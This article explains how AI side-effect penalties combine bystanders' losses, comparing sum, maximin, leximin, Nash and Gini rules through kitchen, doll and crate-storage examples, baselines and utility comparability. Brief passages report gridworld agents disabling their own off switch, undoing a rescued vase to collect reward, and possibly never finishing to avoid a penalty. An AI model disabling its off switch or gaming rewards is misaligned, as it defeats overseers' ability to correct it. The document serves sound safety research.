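# Sum, maximin, Nash and Gini rules for combining bystanders' losses in AI side-effect penalties

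## How an agent's penalty is built from other people's value functions

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change to the world that an AI agent causes while pursuing its goal and that its stated objective doesn't cover. A designer who wants a robot to cross a room might reward it for reaching the far wall and subtract a little for each step. If a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot will break it, because the reward doesn't account for vases and a detour takes extra steps. Designers can't list every possible side effect in advance, so researchers have looked for general penalties, which are terms that lower the agent's reward when it does any kind of damage.

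Some side-effect penalties are based on how the agent affects bystanders, meaning anyone who is affected by its actions but does not control it. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) builds on a remark by Dario Amodei and co-authors that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. It counts a side effect as negative only if it impedes the future wellbeing or agency of others. But a change to a shared kitchen can help one cook and hinder three, and the agent's reward has to be a single number. Somebody must therefore choose an aggregation rule, a function that turns the list of everyone's losses (or everyone's resulting welfare) into one number. That choice determines which bystanders the agent will leave worse off.

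### States, policies and values

Most of this work describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step choice. It has five parts: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the agent can take, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function r(s, a, s′) that gives the number the agent receives at that step, and a discount factor γ that reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Some states are terminal, meaning that the agent can't leave them or receive any more reward after reaching them. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without knowing T or r and learns by trial and error which actions lead to high reward.

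A policy assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to each state. Fix a policy π, and every state s has a value, the total discounted reward that somebody who follows π can expect from there on:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ], where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at the first, second and third steps after s.

Suppose a student gets a reward of −1 for each step and needs 12 steps to cook dinner. With γ = 1, the current state of the kitchen has a value of −12 for her. If a robot then leaves the salt on a high shelf and she needs 13 steps, the value drops to −13, and the difference of 1 is her loss. The value drops as soon as the robot puts the salt there, hours before she walks in, so a designer can penalize the robot for the harm while its own training episode is still running.

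### The considerate agent

Alamdari and colleagues use value functions to define what can be called a considerate agent, one whose reward includes a term for how well others can do after it has acted. Only this agent learns. The others follow fixed policies and act only after it has stopped, and it can neither command nor pay them. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of university students who use a kitchen after a robot has finished in it.

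The agent goes about its task and collects its own reward, r₁(s, a, s′), at each step. When it reaches a terminal state s′ it receives one further payment, which depends on what s′ is worth to the others:

- if s′ is not terminal, the reward is α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′);
- if s′ is terminal, the reward is α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(s′).

F is the aggregate. The agent is unsure what is good for others, so F works from a finite set of possible value functions with a probability P(V) for each. (One V may stand for one person, or for one of several guesses about the same person.) Alamdari and colleagues define F in three ways, with s₀ for the state in which the agent began:

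- expected value: F(s′) = Σ P(V) · V(s′);
- worst-case value: F(s′) = the smallest V(s′) among all V with P(V) above zero;
- expected value capped at its starting level: F(s′) = Σ P(V) · min( V(s′), V(s₀) ).

Under the first two aggregates, the agent can earn reward by helping people as well as by leaving them unharmed. The third removes the reward for helping by capping V(s′) at V(s₀). If V(s′) is above V(s₀), the agent gets the same reward as for changing nothing, and if V(s′) is below, it gets less. The smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀) equals V(s₀) minus the loss, and V(s₀) is a constant, so an agent that maximizes the capped version minimizes the expected loss.

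The three definitions differ in what they measure and in how they combine it across people. The expected value sums welfare levels across people. The capped value sums their losses from a baseline (the initial state, the simplest of several possible choices). The worst-case value takes the lowest welfare level. Alamdari and colleagues define no version in which the agent minimizes the largest loss.

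*Be Considerate*, an earlier preprint by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), warns that an agent under the capped version might still cause harm and do just enough good to counterbalance it. The formula allows this only within a single value function. If a robot breaks a student's chair and then tidies her desk, her value may end up unchanged. But a favour to her roommate, whose value is already at its starting level, earns no credit to offset the broken chair, unless the designer has merged the two students into one value function.

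Other people's value functions let an agent account for problems that its actions cause for others but not for itself. Victoria Krakovna and co-authors had earlier proposed a similar payment based on what the agent itself could still do afterwards. Alamdari and colleagues compared a simplified form of that method with their own expected-value aggregate in four kitchen scenarios, scored at 1 point per action. In one, cooking leaves peanut traces. The agent that considered only its own future took one extra step to clean, which would have been enough for its own needs but left the next cook, who had an allergy, unable to cook. The considerate agent took two steps to disinfect, and the next cook lost nothing. In another scenario, a tall agent put the salt on the top shelf, and the shorter cook who came next needed an extra step to get it. With no added payment, the agent made the next cook's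 task impossible in three of the four kitchens.

### Caring coefficients

Alamdari and colleagues call the two multipliers α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the agent pursues only its original reward and ignores everyone else. With α₁ = 0, its own reward has no effect on its behavior. Between these extremes, α₂ sets how much other people's reward counts relative to the agent's own.

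The rate can be read directly from a variant in the 2021 preprint where two agents work at the same time and share the only key to a factory. At very low α₂, the first agent keeps the key and ends with a reward of −24, while the second can never finish and ends with −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 point, to −25, and raises the second's by 90, to −33, so it becomes worthwhile once α₂ passes 1/90, or about 0.011. Once α₂ passes 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which swaps their rewards and leaves the total at −58.

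A designer can also give each person i a separate coefficient αᵢ. The term added to the agent's reward at the end then becomes γ · Σ αᵢ · E[Vᵢ(s′)], where E[Vᵢ(s′)] averages over the possible value functions of person i. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a garden on the shortest path to an exit, whose owner loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through it. The agent tramples the flowers if the owner's coefficient is 0 and walks around the garden if it is 1. If the coefficient is 10, the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, because the fence stops a third person from walking through the garden, and that loss now counts for 200 points instead of 20. Raising the owner's coefficient from 1 to 10 therefore protects the garden but makes the third person take a longer path.

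Alamdari and colleagues also gave a formula for the worst-off person in 2021, which replaces the sum over people with a minimum: γ · minᵢ ( αᵢ · E[Vᵢ(s′)] ). They report no experiment with it. When values are negative, as with step costs, a larger αᵢ lowers a person's figure and makes it more likely to be the minimum. When values are positive, a larger αᵢ raises her figure, so the agent may stop taking her into account even though the designer meant to give her more weight.

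Because the penalty is applied when the agent finishes, the agent can avoid it by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this does not happen under the expected-value aggregate if γ = 1, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and at least one policy is sure to reach a terminal state. Any policy that might never finish then has an expected return of minus infinity, while a policy that is sure to finish has a finite one. Outside those conditions the incentive to avoid finishing can remain, and they list it among the limitations of their approach.

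### The doll experiment

Alamdari and colleagues compare their three aggregates in one experiment. Six agents enter a shared grid separately, each from its own entry point. Each agent must reach a doll, play with it, leave it somewhere in the grid for the next agent and exit where it entered, losing 1 point per step. Agent 1 is the considerate agent, with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10. Its set of value functions contains each agent's optimal value function for this task, all equally probable. Where agent 1 leaves the doll determines how far the others must walk.

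| What is added to agent 1's own reward | Where an optimal policy leaves the doll |
|---|---|
| Expected value | As close as possible to the majority of the agents |
| Worst-case value | Where the distance to the furthest agent is smallest |
| Expected value capped at its starting level | Where it was |
| Agent 1's own future value (after Krakovna and co-authors) | At agent 1's own entry point |
| Nothing | Nowhere: agent 1 carries it out of the grid |

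Since every step has a reward of −1, a value here is a walking distance with a minus sign. Maximizing the average value therefore minimizes the total walk, so a cluster of nearby agents counts for more than one distant agent. The worst-case aggregate counts only the longest walk, so the agents in the cluster may have to walk further to shorten the distant agent's walk. Under the capped version, agent 1 leaves the doll where it is because moving it would lengthen agent 6's walk, and agent 1 gets no reward for whatever the others might gain.

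The grid contains no chance events, and agent 1 learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. In the 2021 version of the experiment, in which the three aggregates led to the same three placements, the authors first trained the other agents' policies for 900,000 steps and then trained agent 1 for 200,000 steps under each reward. They repeated the whole procedure ten times.

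This example is only a demonstration. It uses a single layout, on which the three aggregates happen to lead to different placements, and the paper provides a map with arrows but not the six agents' walking distances. Every agent's value is measured in steps, so the problem of differing reward scales never arises. The comparison is also complicated because an α₂ of 10 has a different effect under each aggregate. If all six value functions share the weight equally, one step saved for one agent is worth 10/6, or about 1.7 points, so agent 1 will give up one step of its own to save it, but not two. Under the worst-case aggregate, the full 10 falls on the furthest agent, and agent 1 would walk nine extra steps to bring the doll one step closer to it. Some of the difference between two placements could therefore come from how much weight agent 1 gives the others overall, as well as how it weighs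 them against each other.

### What others have tested since

Two years later, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) restated the group's formulas for a different audience in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*. They suggest generalized Gini welfare as another aggregate, with larger caring coefficients for people who have lower expected returns. They did not test it, and their only figure reuses the garden example. Earlier coefficients were each assigned to a particular person, such as the garden's owner, but generalized Gini welfare assigns them by rank, so a person's weight rises when the agent's own plan moves her down the ranking.

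Newer experiments are relevant to the choice of rule for combining people's losses but do not settle it. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a gridworld based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. Their agent has a side-effect penalty, computed from value functions for random rewards, and a separate empathy term. In a layout where the trapped person was off the agent's route, the agent rescued nobody with the penalty alone and had a rescue rate of 99.8 percent with the empathy term added. This is consistent with how a penalty on harm should work, since it gives an agent no reason to improve a bad starting position. Tong and colleagues did not vary the rule for combining people's losses.

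In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of a single bystander. They trained an assistant to help one user on a small grid and tracked the bystander's empowerment, which is roughly how much her actions influence which state comes about. Compared with an assistant that acts at random, the trained one reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the generated grids, depending on its objective and abilities. In a preliminary trial on 110 layouts, they then trained the assistant on an equal-weight sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of those layouts. Training on the sum raised her empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, and the user's reward fell. The trial does test adding the user's and the bystander's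 empowerment, but with only one bystander, the sum of bystanders' losses equals the largest loss, so the trial can't be used to compare the rules for combining them.

*DECAF* (2025) trains agents to allocate resources under generalized Gini welfare, maximin and α-fairness (a family of rules with one adjustable parameter), but without a side-effect penalty. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive from axioms an aggregate of several people's power that gives the most weight to the least powerful. They work out its consequences analytically for toy cases and leave empirical validation to a companion paper. None of these works trains one agent under each of the sum, maximin, the Nash product and generalized Gini welfare and then checks which bystanders lose, so for now the rules have to be compared by calculation.

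### The storage example

A robot must store crates in a building that four people use. Before it acts, the value functions of Ana, Ben and Cem each equal 10, and Dee's equals 4 because the lift she depends on rarely works. Under Plan 1, the robot fills Cem's workshop with the crates. Under Plan 2, it lines the corridor that all four use. Under Plan 3, it fills a room that Ana, Ben and Cem share and Dee never enters.

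| | Ana | Ben | Cem | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robot acts | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Plan 1, welfare level | 10 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Plan 1, loss | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Plan 2, welfare level | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Plan 2, loss | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Plan 3, welfare level | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Plan 3, loss | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The robot's own reward is the same under all three plans, so the α₁ term doesn't affect their ranking, which depends only on the aggregate for any α₂ above zero. The example also assumes that each person has one value function, which the robot knows exactly, and that a point means the same for Ana as for Dee. Alamdari and colleagues describe comparing points between people as a general difficulty for their method, since different agents may gain rewards at very different scales.

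The welfare levels of n people under a plan are x₁, …, xₙ. Each rule ranks plans by the score below, and a higher score is better.

| Rule | Score of a plan |
|---|---|
| Sum rule | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ |
| Maximin | The lowest level |
| Leximin | The lowest level; if two plans tie, the second lowest, then the third, and so on |
| Nash product | (x₁ − d₁) · (x₂ − d₂) · … · (xₙ − dₙ), where dᵢ is person i's disagreement point, the zero from which her gain counts |
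| Generalized Gini welfare | w₁ · (lowest level) + w₂ · (second lowest) + … + wₙ · (highest), with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0 |

These are textbook definitions, and recent papers on learning agents use them with small variations. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) sets every disagreement point in the Nash product to zero and also gives the rule as a sum of logarithms, which ranks outcomes in the same order. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the Gini weights to sum to 1. The rule in the last row of the table includes several of the others as special cases. Equal weights give the same ranking as the sum rule. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a weight of 1 on the lowest level and 0 on everything else gives maximin, and that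 leximin is the limit in which each weight becomes infinitely larger than the next.

When the rules are applied to losses instead of gains, the sum rule picks the plan with the smallest total loss, and maximin picks the plan whose largest loss is smallest. Leximin breaks ties by the second-largest loss. Generalized Gini welfare puts its largest weight on the largest loss. The Nash product can't be converted to losses this way, because it multiplies each person's gain over her disagreement point, which requires her level to be above that point.

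## Counting losses from a baseline or levels of welfare

In the storage example, maximin picks Plan 2 when applied to losses and Plan 3 when applied to welfare levels. The largest loss is 7 under Plan 1, 2 under Plan 2 and 3 under Plan 3. The lowest welfare level is 3 under Plan 1, 2 under Plan 2 and 4 under Plan 3, so maximin on levels ranks Plan 2 last. Everyone loses 2 points under Plan 2. That is a fifth of what Ana had, but it takes Dee from 4 to 2, which is lower than anyone's level under the other plans.

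The sum rule picks Plan 1 either way. If bᵢ is person i's baseline value, her loss is bᵢ − xᵢ, and the total loss is

(b₁ + … + bₙ) − (x₁ + … + xₙ).

The baselines total 34 whichever plan the robot chooses, so the plan with the smallest total loss must also have the largest total welfare.

Maximin on losses picks the plan with the highest value of minᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ). Here each person's own baseline comes off before the comparison, and that can change who counts as worst off. Under Plan 2, Dee has the lowest level of the four, but all four are 2 points below their baselines. Generalized Gini welfare also depends on people's ranks, so it has the same problem. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the three plans score 54, 56 and 58 on levels, which favours Plan 3. Their weighted losses are 28, 20 and 27, which favours Plan 2. If all four people had started at 10, whoever had the largest loss would also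 have the lowest level, and the two versions would always agree. (The Nash product uses a baseline in another way, as its disagreement point.)

### Capping gains

A capped penalty ignores gains above the baseline. Nobody gains in the storage example, so a cap makes no difference there. But suppose Ana and Ben both start at 10, and the robot can put away a later delivery in two ways. It can make space by moving old boxes from Ana's room into Ben's, or it can leave one crate in Ben's room.

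| | Move Ana's boxes to Ben's room | Leave one crate in Ben's room |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare levels of Ana and Ben | 15 and 6 | 10 and 9 |
| Total loss, no cap | −1 (a net gain) | 1 |
| Total loss, cap on the total | 0 | 1 |
| Total loss, cap on each person | 4 | 1 |

A cap on the total removes the robot's reward for the net gain, but Ana's 5 points still offset Ben's 4, and the robot moves the boxes. With a cap on each person, Ana's gain doesn't count, and the robot leaves the crate. Agent 1 left the doll where it was in the doll experiment for the same reason. The sum rule therefore gives the same answer on losses and levels only if nobody's gains are capped. Maximin on losses already ignores anyone who gains, so a cap affects it only when every bystander ends up above her baseline.

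*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) examines a similar choice in adding up changes in an agent's own options. It compares a penalty that counts only decreases, f(d) = max(d, 0), with one that counts changes in either direction, f(d) = |d|. Both apply f to each change before adding. In one test, the agent could disable its own off switch. When the baseline was the agent doing nothing, agents with the first penalty disabled the switch and agents with the second did not. But the second penalty also discourages useful changes. The robot would be penalized 9 points for moving Ana's boxes, because her gain of 5 would count as damage.

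Counting losses per person is harder when the baseline is something that never happened. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with four patients who each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times has the highest total outcome, 30, but on average half the patients do worse than they would have done with medication. Surgery followed by medication has a total of 29 and lowers that share to a quarter. Li and co-authors subtract a penalty proportional to the share of people harmed, so harm to one patient still counts when another's large benefit raises the total.

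Nobody sees how a patient would have done on the other treatment. A designer can estimate the average difference between two treatments from the average outcome of each, but to estimate how many patients did worse, she also needs to know how the two outcomes are correlated within the same patient, which she can't learn from the data. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible correlations.

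### Which baseline?

Alamdari and colleagues leave baselines other than the starting state to future work. Research on side effects has mainly considered three baselines.

| Baseline | What a person's value is compared with | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Her value when the agent began | The agent has a reason to stop changes it did not cause |
| Inaction from the start | Her value if the agent had never acted | The agent has a reason to undo the good it was asked to do |
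| Inaction at each step | Her value if the agent had skipped its latest action | The agent has no reason to repair harm it has already set in motion |

Krakovna and co-authors demonstrated the first two problems in 2018 with small gridworlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, two of their three penalties led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible. Neither inaction baseline had this effect. In another, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the belt. With inaction from the start as the baseline, some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken if they had never acted. Comparing each action with inaction at that step removed the incentive to put the vase back.

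Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues formally defined the first problem, the interference incentive, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), two years before *Be Considerate*. A side-effect term creates this incentive if, when it is the agent's only reward, some policy earns more than the default policy, such as doing nothing.

Their solution simulates the default policy for as many steps as the agent has taken. The agent gets credit for a possible future task only up to what the default would have allowed. In a world without chance events, the credited value is min( V(s), V(s′) ), where s is the agent's state and s′ is the state that the default policy would have reached. Alamdari and co-authors use the same cap, but with the starting state in place of the do-nothing state s′. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their version removes the incentive to interfere in such worlds.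 In the sushi gridworld, an agent with exact calculations interfered once per episode without the baseline and never with it. With a neural-network approximation, the baseline reduced the average from 0.64 to 0.05. The baseline did not change the number of side effects in the other gridworlds.

The 2020 paper also recommends inaction from the start over the stepwise baseline that the 2018 paper favoured. In its example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty that includes future effects applies when the agent opens the door. But once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If the penalty instead uses the world in which the agent never acted as its baseline, the agent has a reason to go back and close the door.

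In *Be Considerate*, other people act only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't interfere while they act. Interference becomes a problem again if bystanders act while the agent works. If Ben borrows a ladder that Cem wanted, a starting-state penalty penalizes the agent for Cem's loss, which gives it a reason to stop Ben.

Later work has not agreed on a baseline. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that doing nothing can be disastrous, for instance when an agent is driving on a highway. The 2018 paper described a related problem, in which the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in a car if doing nothing would have crashed the car anyway. *Low impact agency* (2023) objects that a baseline of inaction from the start pushes an agent to reverse its earlier actions even when the reversal does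 harm. Tong and colleagues returned to the stepwise baseline in 2025, partly because comparing with inaction from the start can penalize a single action again at every later step. That objection doesn't apply to the considerate agent, which is penalized once, at the end.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes a no-action scenario as the usual reference point in this literature. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way of pricing the side effects of AI agents in which a contract names the default action in advance, so that an operator can't wait to see the charge and pick the default that makes it smallest.

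### Small losses that pile up

If a robot works in the same building for weeks and its designer resets the baseline before each task, the penalty doesn't include harm from earlier tasks. Suppose the robot receives one delivery a week for seven weeks. It can put each delivery in Cem's workshop, which lowers his welfare by 1 point, or in Ana's room, which lowers hers by 2. With a new baseline every week, a robot using maximin on losses chooses the workshop every time, because a loss of 1 is smaller than a loss of 2. After seven weeks Cem has fallen from 10 to 3, as far as under Plan 1, although no weekly penalty included a loss above 1.

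If the baseline stays at the first week, the robot compares accumulated losses. In the third week, a delivery to the workshop would raise Cem's loss to 3, while a delivery to Ana's room would leave them both at 2, so the robot uses Ana's room. If leximin breaks the ties, Cem has lost 5 points and Ana 4 after seven weeks. The largest loss is 5 instead of 7, and the total is 9 instead of 7. The sum rule uses the workshop every week under either baseline, because the weekly losses add up to the total loss since the first week.

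Resetting a capped baseline also removes the reward for repairs. Suppose the robot could empty the workshop in the eighth week and give Cem his 7 points back. This cancels a loss of 7 if losses are measured from the first week, but if the baseline is reset to the eighth week, it is a gain above the baseline and the cap makes it worth nothing. The open door in the 2020 paper is an example of the same problem within a single task.

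Leximin on levels would make the same seven choices as leximin with the fixed baseline. It needs no record of the first week because Cem's current level already reflects everything that has happened to him.

### The case for losses and the case for levels

One argument for counting losses is that harm is comparative. On the counterfactual comparative account, which *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) summarizes, a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. Dee's level is 4 whether the robot broke the lift or found it broken, but the robot is responsible only if it broke the lift. Maximin can also miss losses when it is applied to levels. As long as Dee is at 4, the robot can push Ana from 10 down to 4 without changing the lowest level, whereas maximin on losses would penalize it by 6 points.

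Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that theft is harmful even if somebody else reimburses the victim. A considerate agent would miss this harm, because a value function that anticipates the repayment shows no loss.

Whether someone would be better off without an action depends on what we assume would have happened instead. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss a hospital that could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. Adding up everyone's welfare favours killing him. They argue that if the default is for everyone to continue in their current state of health, killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. But this works only if the patients' default includes their decline towards death. If their baseline is the value of being alive today, leaving Billy alone produces five losses,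 and the sum of losses also favours killing him.

Beckers and co-authors raise a similar objection to the way Richens and co-authors compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest. The second cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Either way, 80 percent survive. If the default is no treatment, the first harms nobody and the second harms 10 percent, which fits doctors' preference for the first. But under that default, a doctor who withholds both treatments also harms nobody.

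The main argument for counting levels of welfare is that a baseline can entrench disadvantage. Lindner and colleagues note that side-effect penalties rely on the assumption that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, finds that each baseline relies on a different version of this assumption: the world already suits people, it will come to suit them if the agent does nothing, or it keeps readjusting to what the agent does. The first version is false for Dee, whose lift is broken.

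A baseline can also fall as people get used to less. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either restores her to full health (1) or, with a probability p below 0.5, kills her (0). If her default is full health, the medication causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of p, so surgery is better. If she has grown used to the medication and her default is 0.5, the medication causes no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.5p, so the medication is better, although her prospects are the same.

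Losses don't have to be counted from the status quo. If the designer sets Dee's baseline at 10, as though the lift worked, the largest losses under the three plans become 7, 8 and 6, and maximin picks Plan 3. But this is maximin on levels again, and it overlooks the same things. Beckers and co-authors wouldn't count Dee's whole shortfall from 10 as harm, because they measure harm from the default or the best alternative outcome, whichever is lower, and no plan leaves Dee above 4. On their measure the largest harms are 5, 2 and 3, so maximin picks Plan 2 again.

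The designer can also keep the original baseline and give Dee's loss a larger caring coefficient. Any coefficient above 1.5 makes her loss of 2 under Plan 2 count for more than the losses of 3 under Plan 3, so maximin on losses picks Plan 3. The robot still gets no penalty for a lift it didn't break, and it still gets a penalty of 6 points for pushing Ana down to 4. But someone has to notice that Dee is badly off and choose the coefficient before the robot starts.

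## Putting different people's value functions on one scale

The storage example assumes that a point means the same for Ana as for Dee. That can be true when a designer measures everyone's loss in the same physical unit, such as the steps in the doll experiment. But if the designer learns each person's value function from behavior, the units are arbitrary, and changing one person's units can change which plan the robot chooses.

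### Why behavior doesn't reveal units

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a person's reward function from what she does. Suppose a program watches a student cook and finds that she always takes as few steps as she can. A reward of −1 per step and a reward of −10 per step both explain this, because she would behave the same way under either. If a robot leaves the salt on the high shelf and she has to take one extra step to get it, she loses 1 point under the first reward and 10 under the second.

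More generally, if V describes a person's preferences, then so does

V′ = a · V + b, for any a > 0 and any b.

If V′ = aV + b with a > 0, then V′ is a positive affine transformation of V. The expected value of V′ is a times the expected value of V, plus b, so V and V′ rank policies the same way. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that an observer therefore can't tell the two apart, even if she has learned everything else about the person correctly.

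Some comparisons within one person remain meaningful. Cem loses 7 points under Plan 1 and 2 points under Plan 2, so his loss is 3.5 times as large under Plan 1, and any positive affine transformation of his values preserves that ratio. But the ratio between Cem's 7 points and Ana's 3 can change, because his values and hers can be multiplied by different numbers.

The constant b is added to the total value, not to the reward for each step. In a task that can end, adding a positive constant to each step's reward gives a person more reward for taking longer. If a designer added 2 points to every step, the student would earn 1 point per step and would prefer never to finish dinner. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia avoid this problem by studying tasks that run forever, where the constant changes every policy's value by the same amount.

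### Multiplying Cem's values by 10

Suppose the program returns Cem's values multiplied by 10 and everyone else's as before.

| | Ana | Ben | Cem | Dee | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robot acts | 10 | 10 | 100 | 4 | |
| Plan 1 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 4 | 70 |
| Plan 2 | 8 | 8 | 80 | 2 | 26 |
| Plan 3 | 7 | 7 | 70 | 4 | 36 |

The total losses used to be 7, 8 and 9, and the sum rule picked Plan 1, but now it picks Plan 2. Leximin on levels switches from Plan 3 to Plan 1. Cem's level under Plan 1 was the lowest of the four and is now the highest, and Dee now has the lowest level under all three plans. Plans 1 and 3 tie at her level of 4, so leximin picks Plan 1 because its second-lowest level is 10, compared with 7 under Plan 3.

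Cem's situation has not changed, but the sum rule now selects a plan that spares his workshop, and leximin selects Plan 1, which fills it with crates. Larger numbers give his losses more weight in the sum, but they also make him look better off, so leximin no longer gives him priority. Multipliers far below 10 are enough to change both choices. The sum rule stops selecting Plan 1 once the multiplier passes 1.2, and leximin starts selecting it at about 2.3.

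If the program adds 10 to all of Cem's values, his losses don't change, so the sum rule still picks Plan 1. Leximin on levels again switches to Plan 1, because Cem no longer looks badly off. Constants don't affect maximin on losses either, but multipliers can. It still picks Plan 2 when Cem's values are 10 times as large, but switches to Plan 1 when they are a tenth as large, because his loss of 7 then counts as 0.7.

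### Which comparisons each rule needs

Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, summarize a theorem that connects these effects. Social choice theorists proved its parts decades ago, among them Claude d'Aspremont, Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts. In the theorem, a rule takes everyone's value function and returns a complete and consistent ranking of the plans. It has to satisfy two axioms:

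- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone strictly prefers one plan to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of two plans depends only on people's values for those two plans.

A third axiom, anonymity, is optional. It requires the ranking to stay the same when people swap value functions. Shilov and colleagues also derive a technical condition, continuity, from the assumptions about comparability.

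The designer then decides which comparisons between people are meaningful. If a comparison is meaningless, a transformation that affects only that comparison must not change the ranking of plans, and this requirement eliminates most rules for combining losses.

| What the designer can compare between people | Transformations that must not change the ranking | Permissible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Levels only | The same increasing function for everyone | Maximin |
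| Units only | The same multiplier for everyone, a separate constant for each | A weighted sum |
| Levels and units | The same multiplier and the same constant for everyone | The average plus a term that depends on how far each person is from it |
| Neither | A separate multiplier and a separate constant for each | None, or the Nash product with a benchmark if the designer relaxes independence |

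If only levels can be compared across people, a designer can tell that Dee is worse off than Ana but not whether Dee's loss is larger than Ana's. Maximin needs only comparisons of levels. The result also requires a mild equity condition, since a rule that ranked plans by their best-off person would meet the other conditions. Leximin breaks maximin's ties by comparing more levels, so it needs the same kind of information.

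If only the units of people's value functions are comparable, the designer can compare losses but can't tell who is worse off. Anonymity makes the weights in the sum equal. If levels are comparable too, the designer can choose from many rules, including the equal-weight sum, maximin and generalized Gini welfare.

Learned value functions leave the designer in the last row. Independence lets the rule look at only two numbers per person when it ranks two plans, and a separate transformation can turn Cem's 3 and 8 into 0 and 1, or into 0 and 1,000,000. All that remains is which plan each person prefers. That is the information in a set of ballots, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that with three or more plans, no rule can turn ballots into a consistent ranking under these axioms unless one person decides everything. (A rule that always follows Ana does satisfy both axioms, so the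 "none" in the table also depends on anonymity, or at least on a ban on dictators.)

Weakening independence avoids this problem. The designer names a benchmark outcome that nobody prefers to any of the plans, and the ranking of two plans may then also depend on people's values for the benchmark. With this change, the theorem gives the Nash product of gains over the benchmark. Rescaling one person's values doesn't affect the ranking, because the new multiplier changes every plan's score by the same factor. The product of welfare levels satisfies the original axioms without a benchmark if every value is positive, each person's zero is meaningful, and only the multipliers are unknown.

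Maximin on losses breaks independence because it uses a baseline, so it is not a counterexample, even though it needs only comparable units and is not a sum. When the designer raised Dee's baseline from 4 to 10, maximin on losses switched from Plan 2 to Plan 3, although nobody's value for either plan had changed. The sum of losses keeps independence because the baselines cancel.

The theorem covers only how the aggregate ranks plans. But a considerate agent also weighs the aggregate against its own reward, so an unknown multiplier can change how much of its own reward the robot will give up to avoid harm, even when the ranking of the three storage plans stays the same.

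Comparability is partly the designer's decision. Shilov and colleagues discuss drivers who share a road, where the designer can treat the same travel-time data in three ways. If she counts delays in minutes, she can compare both levels and units, since everyone has 24 hours in a day. If she converts minutes into money and ignores differences in income, she can compare only units. She may also refuse to compare delays at all, on the grounds that long-distance commuters accepted a longer drive in exchange for a larger house.

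### Range normalization

A designer who wants to use the sum or maximin with learned values has to bring in a scale from somewhere else. The usual source is the set of available options. Range normalization gives each person's worst option a value of 0 and her best option a value of 1:

Different people's value functions can be put on one scale by replacing each Vᵢ with (Vᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ), where minᵢ and maxᵢ are person i's lowest and highest values over all policies.

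Any multiplier or added constant in Vᵢ cancels out. In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens proposed adding utilities on this scale and derived the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms.

Each person's losses are now weighted by 1 divided by her range. Over the three storage plans, Ana's and Ben's values run from 7 to 10, Cem's from 3 to 8 and Dee's from 2 to 4. A loss of 1 point therefore counts as 1/3 for Ana or Ben, 1/5 for Cem and 1/2 for Dee. With these weights, the sum rule picks Plan 1.

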